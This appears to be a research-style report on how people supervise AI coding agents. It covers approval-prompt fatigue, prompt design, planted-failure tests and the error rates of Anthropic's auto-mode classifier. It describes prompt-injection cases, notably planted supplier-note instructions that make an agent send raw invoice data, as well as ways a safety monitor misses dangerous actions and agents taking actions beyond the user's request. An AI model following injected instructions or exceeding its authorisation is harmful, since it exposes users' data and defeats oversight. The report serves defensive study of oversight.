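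The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for sensitive uses were originally due in August 2026. When the European Commission proposed the postponement, it cited delays in technical standards it had requested from standards bodies in 2023, on subjects including human oversight. A standard could make the duties much more concrete, for example by requiring providers to test how many failures supervisors catch.

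Even if Articles 14 and 26 had been in force, they would probably not have covered the cases in Tempe, at Hugging Face or in Australia. Cars have their own EU safety rules, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. Whether a coding agent counts as high-risk depends on what an organisation uses it for, and the ability to delete files or send data to strangers is not enough by itself.

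Australia is considering a law that would make companies report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a law. It could have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the breach, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

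## What helps supervisors stay effective?

Organisations can try to keep supervisors attentive by changing how long they watch, how many decisions they face and what they see before each one, since telling them to concentrate does little. Researchers have tested some of these changes far better than others. Few of the trials involved people supervising AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from older kinds of monitoring.

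### Rest breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after half an hour of watching restored performance completely, but keeping one display watched this way would take two people. Later researchers tried shorter interruptions. In Ariga and Lleras (2011), people who twice switched briefly to a different task during a 40-minute monitoring task showed no decline. Helton and Russell (2015) found that complete rest restored detection better than a change of task did. The results differ on how much a change of task helps, but both support interrupting the watch.

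Under EU aviation security rules, airport screeners who review an uninterrupted stream of X-ray images should normally do so for no more than 20 minutes, then do something else for at least 10. Three people can therefore rotate to keep two screens staffed, while whoever is off-screen searches bags or directs passengers. Laboratory results do not establish 20 minutes as the right limit, since much of the decline in vigilance can happen earlier.

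For supervisors of AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between work with and without AI, and shifts that divide a long-running task among several people. There are no trial results for these proposals. With shifts, someone who takes over an agent halfway through a task also has to learn what it has already done, whereas an airport screener can usually judge the next bag without knowing about the last one.

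### Fewer and better-chosen alarms

Operators of refineries and chemical plants had too many alarms long before AI agents existed. Control systems made alarms cheap to add, and one fault could set off hundreds. ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for these industries, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable over the long run and about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood.

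A developer who answers 50 approval prompts in an hour gets about eight every ten minutes, four times the manageable alarm rate of about two. The comparison is loose, because a plant alarm can take minutes to diagnose, while a prompt takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. The standard's definition of an alarm is more useful here than its numbers. An alarm must require a response from the operator, so a message that never requires one belongs in a log.

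Applying this to agents requires deciding which permission prompts are unnecessary, and past approvals are a poor guide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a product stopped asking about whatever its user always approved, it would give the most freedom to agents whose users had stopped reading the prompts. It is safer to drop prompts based on what an action could damage and whether anyone could undo it.

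Yan's experiment included a small test of whether fewer prompts help. For one group, a model automatically approved 8 of the 18 actions the agent proposed, each of which was necessary for the task. Participants decided on the other 10, which included all 7 excessive actions. They blocked no more of the excessive actions than the group that answered all 18 prompts, even though having fewer harmless actions to review should have made the excessive ones easier to spot.

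Eighteen prompts in a few minutes were probably too few to tire anyone, so this result is weak evidence of how a developer would handle a three-hundredth prompt. Participants may also have approved some actions because they thought them acceptable, not because their attention lapsed. Of the 34 people who answered every prompt, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but which many travellers would welcome.

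### When sending less to a person is safer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which contrasts two guards for the same coding agent, Emre Turan simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews and then declines. At review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per review until the 65th, and stays at 20% after that. A guard, which combines fixed rules with an AI model, scores the risk of each action. It sends actions above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the others run.

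| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while having the guard send 64% of actions lets 42% through. Sending too few is also unsafe, because more of the dangerous actions then run without the reviewer seeing them.

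No human reviewer took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and says the advantage of sending fewer actions to the reviewer follows directly from it. He also labelled the 125 actions himself and classed 83 of them as dangerous, a far higher share than in any ordinary session. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. A real organisation therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many actions to send to a person.

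The benefit of sending fewer actions to the reviewer also depends on how well the guard separates safe actions from dangerous ones. Even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five, so each extra review raises the expected number caught. A guard that withheld actions from review at random would therefore only let more dangerous actions through. Withholding actions helps when they are mostly safe, because the reviewer then sees more of the dangerous ones while still fresh.

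The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions give the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. If it sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer starts to tire. These results assume that the guard sends the malicious action for review. An attacker who could make that action look routine would find the more selective guard easier to beat.

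### Approving plans or single actions

An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan or of each action. A person who reads a plan can stop a bad idea before any work begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a user might approve a plan to delete last year's test files, and the agent might then run a command that names the folder one level up and deletes the whole project.

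Plan approval is also weak against prompt injection, because the agent often reads the attacker's text only after the person has approved the plan.

Approving actions one at a time can fail because each action looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

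A sensible compromise is for the supervisor to approve the plan and let the system carry out its reversible steps without asking. The system would then need approval before any action that is irreversible or outside the plan. No trial seems to have compared approving plans with approving individual actions on the same tasks, so when to use each is still a matter of judgement.

### What an approval prompt should display

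Hossain and colleagues tested whether a fuller prompt would help people catch actions like the one in the invoice example. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of a prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 actions, six of which broke the user's instructions. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the pooled approvals by treating each refusal as an alarm.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
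|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It includes the user's original instruction but no judgment about whether the action violates it.

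People given fuller prompts were better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones and more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helped further. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often with prompts organised this way than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

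The consequence statement did not help when a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the statement. A wrong statement could also do harm, because people might trust it and not check. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should test this by showing people false or incomplete summaries.

Fuller prompts take about twice as long to judge as short ones. At the median times, a supervisor who did nothing else could judge about 220 short prompts an hour but only 108 of the fullest. Participants also rated the fuller prompts as more demanding to judge, at 43 points out of 100 compared with 27 for the short ones. If an organisation improves its prompts without reducing their number, people may stop reading them. The trial could not show this, since each person answered only 12 prompts and had good reason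 to expect an unsafe one.

More detail does not always help supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display was a long list of the agent's steps interspersed with summaries, and participants using it missed small errors that had large effects. Hossain and colleagues report that a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

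### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI system's answer first tend to let it influence how they judge the case. *Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept the answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Comparison groups saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

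| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all questions, however, participants in the forcing groups picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the answer immediately. They seem to have lost most of the benefit by making more mistakes when the AI was right. Cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile for supervisors of AI agents, since wrongly refusing a safe action usually does much less harm than approving a dangerous one.

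The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The experiment supports making people pause or think, but it does not show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

Users dislike cognitive forcing, but only mildly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that gave immediate answers (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the one whose users catch the fewest errors.

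Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who do enjoy it benefited more, so the supervisors who most need cognitive forcing may benefit least from it.

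Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the method on plans, so their experiment is more relevant to agents. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Beforehand, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and others did both or neither.

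People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered changes but not significantly fewer than those who had no questions to answer. Participants nevertheless found the questions about changes more helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants, but its results contradict the raw results. In the model, examining assumptions more than halved the odds of an accurate review, compared with answering no questions. The model reverses the order of all four groups, and it also shows the tasks with errors as easier, although they were harder in the raw results. The researchers may have accidentally set up the model to predict inaccurate reviews instead of accurate ones, which could explain the reversals. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence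 either for or against cognitive forcing.

This method is hard to apply to approval prompts, because few people could say in advance which command an agent should run. But they could say which folders or accounts the task should involve, and the prompt could then show any difference between their answer and what the command would affect.

### Practice without the machine

Doing a task by hand can renew supervisors' attention to the machine and preserve the skill they need to judge it.

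Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of manual control on attention in 1996, using a flight simulation much like the one in the 1992 experiment. Participants first caught few of the automation's failures. Some then took over the automated task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures, while participants whose automation had run throughout did not improve in the same way. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the practice probably reminded them what to look for.

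The evidence on skill comes mostly from pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

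If software work is similar, developers who practise without an agent should work out how a program ought to behave and find faults in it, rather than type routine code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, but no trial has shown that it makes people better at supervising agents. The direct loss to an organisation is easy to estimate, because it is the time the agent would have saved during that work.

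### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous actions, and neither is influenced by the other. The first misses 40%, and the second catches 60% of those. Together they catch

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84, or 84%

Now suppose the second reviewer knows that the first has approved the action, trusts that judgement and catches only 20% of what the first missed. Together they catch

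0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68, or 68%

The organisation still pays for two reviews, but the second adds 8 percentage points to the share of errors caught instead of 24. The first reviewer may also relax, knowing that someone else will check. If the first then catches only 50%, the two together catch 60%, no more than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

Reviewers who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Anthropic's testers did not see the classifier's decisions, yet they blocked 15% of the commands it blocked and 5% of those it allowed. A calculation that assumes reviewers' errors are independent will therefore often underestimate how often they all make the same mistake.

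Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. Only 36 of those checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, and errors were about as common as with a single check. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, although those nurses may also be more careful in other ways.

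Airline cockpits also rely on a second person, with one pilot flying and the other monitoring. Dismukes and Berman (2010) observed 60 flights for NASA and recorded 899 deviations from procedure. The crews caught only 18% of them. They probably catch a larger share of serious errors, because many of these deviations were minor and a pilot may notice a harmless slip without mentioning it.

A second reviewer of an agent's actions should see the evidence before learning the first reviewer's decision. Adding this reviewer doubles the reviewing time and increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of safe actions, and either can block an action alone, together they block up to 10% of safe actions. That may be acceptable for a few irreversible actions, such as large payments, but hardly for every command.

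### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | Evidence that it improves detection | Tested on supervisors of AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Rest breaks | Repeated laboratory experiments on monitoring | No |
| Short periods of manual work | A controlled experiment with older automation | No |
| Fuller approval prompts | One small trial, with a clear trend as prompts gave more information | Yes |
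| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | One success, one failure and one unclear result | Only on AI plans for writing tasks |
| Fewer approvals | Laboratory evidence that a fast flow of events harms detection, a simulation, and no gain in one short trial | Yes, with at most 18 prompts |
| A second reviewer | Sound in theory if reviewers are independent, but disappointing in hospitals and cockpits | No |
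| Approving plans instead of actions | No direct comparison | No |

Breaks are the best-supported remedy, though they may not bring the largest benefit. They can restore lost attention, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. For people who answer approval prompts, fewer prompts with more detail in each could plausibly help more than rest, although the evidence for this is weaker. The two changes also belong together, because fewer prompts leave people more time to read each one.

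## How can an organisation test whether its supervisors would catch a failure?

An organisation that relies on human approval usually has figures such as how many prompts people approve and how many incidents have come to light. It can learn very little from them about the hit rate, the share of failures that supervisors catch. To measure that, it has to plant fake failures, similar to the tests airports already use on luggage screeners.

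### Why the usual figures mislead

A log with a name beside every approval shows who clicked, but not whether they read the prompt. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 999 of every 1,000, and one who never reads them approves all 1,000. A lower approval rate isn't reassuring either, because someone can reject 3% of prompts and still approve the dangerous one.

A year without known incidents is also weak evidence. Suppose a team answers 24,000 prompts a year and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, or 2.4 a year on average. If the team approved every dangerous prompt and the organisation discovered half of the resulting incidents, the chance of a year with no known incident would still be about 30% (e^−1.2).

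The time people spend on each prompt is slightly more useful. Nobody can read a long prompt in one second, so very short times are good evidence of inattention. Longer times are weaker evidence of attention, because the person may have been doing something else. Better detection also doesn't always take longer. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a change to a search task raised the share of targets that students found from 68% to 76%, but they spent no longer on displays without a target.

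Two reviewers can agree most of the time simply because both approve nearly everything. If each rejects 3% of prompts at random, they will agree on about 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). A better measure is how often both reviewers rejected a prompt that at least one of them rejected. If they often did, they are at least responding to something in the prompts.

Agreement among screeners does not show who is right. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 airport screeners to look for flaws in fake X-ray images. When a screener reported one of the rarer flaws, such as an unnatural colour, the others usually disagreed. That screener may have imagined the flaw or been the only one to notice it.

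### Fake threats in real luggage

Many airports test their screeners with *threat image projection*. The software either adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete X-ray of a bag containing a threat between the X-rays of real bags. The EU's 2015 aviation security rules forbid giving screeners any sign that a fake is coming. Screeners log in individually, and the system stores their results for at least 12 months.

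A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a fake. A message also appears when the screener misses a fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these tests. At the European airport it covered, 2.9% of images contained a fake. After finding one, the screener had to inspect the image again with the fake removed, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If the screener had flagged something other than a fake, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives.

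Airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training. Under the EU rules, those who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

The fakes are also meant to improve detection by making threats less rare and giving screeners feedback. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by a message pointing out the T, helped students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. The researchers attribute the benefit to students expecting more targets, not to the feedback alone. The planted displays made up a sixth of the total, a far larger share than at the airport, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

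Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that feedback should motivate screeners and improve their performance, but they base this on general research about feedback and did not measure either effect.

### Do the scores predict real detection?

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes that 728 screeners saw over four years. They first asked how many fakes it takes to compare screeners reliably. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A value of 0.7 is enough for a rough comparison, but experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone.

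It took about 100 fakes per screener to reach 0.7. A standard formula predicts the effect of more tests. If the number grows by a factor of k, a reliability of r becomes

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Doubling the number of fakes to 200 would therefore raise the reliability from 0.70 to about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481, more than most screeners saw in six months.

The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had almost 50% higher odds of finding an item. But screeners detected a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so an organisation can't assume that someone who catches 90% of fakes would catch 90% of real threats.

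### How planted tests can go wrong

People may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the danger. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of fakes projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags. Fakes for agent supervisors could have similar flaws, such as always naming a folder that does not exist.

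Familiarity may also inflate scores. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, either because screeners got better or because they had seen the same fakes before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, they became harder to tell apart, and the number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

A test may also make supervisors better at catching only the failures it includes. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both a T and an O but planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Planting only dangerous deletions may therefore not help supervisors notice more data theft.

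Frequent tests also change the behaviour they measure. If realistic fake failures raised the share of failures from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in 100, the supervisor in the earlier calculation would catch 89% of them instead of 28%. The supervisor would be more alert to real failures that resembled the fakes, but only while testing continued. They would also refuse about one safe action in ten instead of one in a thousand.

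Finally, a screener who has only ever seen fake threats may relax when told that a suspicious bag contains no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore also recommend frequent covert tests, which cover hand searches too.

### What fake phishing emails have taught

Many companies run a similar test by sending their staff fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link usually gets a page of advice.

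*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation, who each received one fake email a month for eight months. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a group that got no advice after clicking. Training reduced the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

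The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If a company sent the holiday email first and the Outlook email later, its click rate could fall sharply even if its staff had not improved. To measure a change, it has to use equally difficult tests before and after, or give the same test to a comparison group at the same time.

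A single test also gives a poor idea of who is vulnerable. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

Other large studies cast doubt on the training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that advice given after a click did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found some benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder, since employees rarely read the material. Lain and colleagues also found that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. A supervisor who spots a dangerous prompt should likewise have an easy way to warn everyone else.

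In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the first click and the advice that followed it raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. That conclusion fits the lower estimate well, but the upper estimate would be about two-thirds of the raw 11-point gap.

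Staff at the university clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails and reported only 5.6%. They recognised and deleted some of the rest, but many were never opened, so the share of emails that staff didn't click on doesn't measure how many they detected. Approval prompts are better tests in this respect because the agent waits for an answer.

The effect on trust is uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite some studies in which employees valued the fake emails as a chance to learn, and others that found stress and fatigue. The healthcare organisation promised that results would not affect anyone's employment. That seems fair, but Hydari and colleagues suggest that failing without consequences may embolden people. They found that employees who engaged with the advice were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

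### How many planted failures are enough?

Suppose a team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of failures. If it actually missed 5%, its chance of catching all of n planted failures would be 0.95ⁿ. For 59 failures, that is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A team that missed 5% or more of failures would be unlikely to get a perfect score. With 58 planted failures, a team that missed 5% would have a 0.051 chance of catching them all, which is slightly too high.

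If the team misses one failure in 59, it can claim only that it misses fewer than about 7.8% of failures. To allow for one miss and still claim a rate below 5%, it needs a larger test from the start.

| Misses allowed | Planted failures needed | Chance that a team which catches 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The last column shows that nearly half of the teams that catch 99% of failures would fail the smallest test, which requires a perfect score. The organisation has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it planned 59 and added 34 more, to reach 93, after the supervisors missed one, a team that really misses 5% of failures would have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

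Detecting poor supervision takes far fewer tests. A team that catches 3 of 10 planted failures can be 95% confident that its hit rate is below about 61%.

These calculations assume the tests are independent and apply only to failures like the planted ones. They also ignore false alarms, so a team that refused every prompt would pass. Suppose two teams each catch 54 of 60 planted failures, but one refuses 2% of safe actions and the other 30%. The first team is much better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, with a d′ of about 3.3 compared with 1.8.

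False alarms can be difficult to count. Buser and colleagues could not count them because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. Developers' refusals are just as ambiguous, but a refusal button with two options, "looks dangerous" and "not what I want", would separate most cases.

### A test plan for a small team

Suppose five developers each answer about 100 approval prompts a day, or about 30,000 in total over 12 weeks. One planted test per person per week makes 60 tests, or about 1 prompt in 500. Sixty tests are enough to support the 5% claim if nobody misses any, and they would be much rarer than the fakes at the airport.

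The tests should cover the failures that would hurt the organisation most. This team could use four kinds:

- deleting files outside the project;
- sending a password or private file to an outside address;
- installing an unfamiliar package;
- an ordinary-looking action that breaks the user's instructions.

Each fake failure should be new, and some should look routine, as a real attack would. Someone outside the team should write them and keep the mix of difficulty the same each quarter.

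The software pauses the agent and displays the fake prompt before the next real one. Approving the fake prompt runs nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The supervisor then sees a message that the prompt was a test, followed by the real prompt.

Those testers did worse later in a session, so each developer should get every kind of fake three times: once in the first 10 prompts of a session, once between the 11th and 49th, and once after the 50th. That makes 12 tests per person and 20 in total for each part of the session. The same people take the early and late tests, so the organisation can compare the two scores fairly.

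The developers should know that tests will happen, but not when. They should treat every suspicious prompt as real until they receive a message that it was a test. The security team needs the schedule so that it doesn't investigate a test as a real attack.

Before the first test, the team should agree which results will lead to which changes.

| Result after 12 weeks | Response |
|---|---|
| All 60 caught and fewer than 5% of safe actions refused as dangerous | Keep the arrangement and continue testing with new fakes |
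| A few missed, with no clear pattern | Add an independent second reviewer for irreversible actions |
| Many more missed late in sessions than early | Reduce the number of prompts or shorten sessions |
| One kind missed much more often than the others | Change what the prompt displays for that kind of action |
| Half or more missed | Stop relying on approvals, and withdraw the agent's permission for irreversible actions until a new test goes better |
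| 5% or more of safe actions refused as dangerous | Make the prompts clearer, then test again |

The 5% limit on false alarms is a judgement, and a team handling large payments might accept a higher one. Small differences between groups of tests may be due to chance. If developers caught 18 of 20 early fakes and 10 of 20 late ones, the team should act on the difference, but catching 16 and 13 would be weak evidence of a decline.

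All of these responses change the arrangement rather than the person. Sharpe and colleagues argue that when a tired operator misses something after hours of watching a poorly designed display, the design is mainly at fault. Twelve tests each are also far too few to rank the developers. Even if each of the five caught 80% of failures on average, there would be about a 31% chance that at least one caught 7 or fewer of the 12.

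The team should also run a covert test of the whole system once a quarter. Someone could write an email that the agent will read and hide in it an instruction to send a dummy file to an address the organisation controls. If the agent ignores the instruction, no prompt appears and the supervisor isn't tested, so these tests can't replace the 60 planted prompts.

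## Can software do the watching instead?

If tests show that supervisors miss too many dangerous actions, an organisation can give most of the checking to software. The best-documented example is *auto mode*, a classifier-based setting in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March 2026, and it became the default on most plans that August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted sessions still started with manual approval.

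### What the classifier checks

In Claude Code, the agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because a developer can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project folder.

It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could bias its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything that looks like prompt injection.

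This design can withhold information the classifier needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks up a job number and cancels that job. The classifier receives the number but not the list it came from, so it may be unable to identify whose job it is.

Each check starts with a quick pass that gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If this pass flags the action, a slower second pass reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

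Many decisions depend on what the user has authorised. Anthropic explains in its documentation that the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply even if the user asks for the action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If a script is running the agent with nobody to ask, the session ends.

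### Published error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
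| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Dangerous action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Combining the first two rows gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for both, while c rises from about −0.1 to 0.8. So the full classifier is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and it flags actions less readily.

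The 17% comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones.

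In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, for example because the user had made a vague request or approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 safe ones. Only one block in six would be justified, but after most of the mistaken blocks, the agent would just have to try again, and the user wouldn't be affected.

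### Does auto mode prevent harm in real use?

When Anthropic compared flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm that scored 7 or more counted as serious, but the gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

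The same figures could arise even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them involve serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those are harmful. If it flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions trigger flags, 2.4% are harmful. Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode.

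Users chose their own mode, so auto mode would also look safer than it is if those who kept manual approval had riskier work. Another bias could make auto mode look less safe than it is, because its agents can work longer without interruption and so have more opportunities to cause harm in a single session.

The grader is also a model, and it has to decide what the user asked for, which is where the classifier most often goes wrong. If both models mistake the same vague requests for permission, the grader will miss some of the harm the classifier let through. A stronger study would randomly assign willing users to a mode and have people grade a random sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used.

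### Tests by outsiders

The first independent evaluation had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. The requests were often vague, and the items the agent was allowed to change closely resembled others it had to leave alone.

| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
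|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 actions that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

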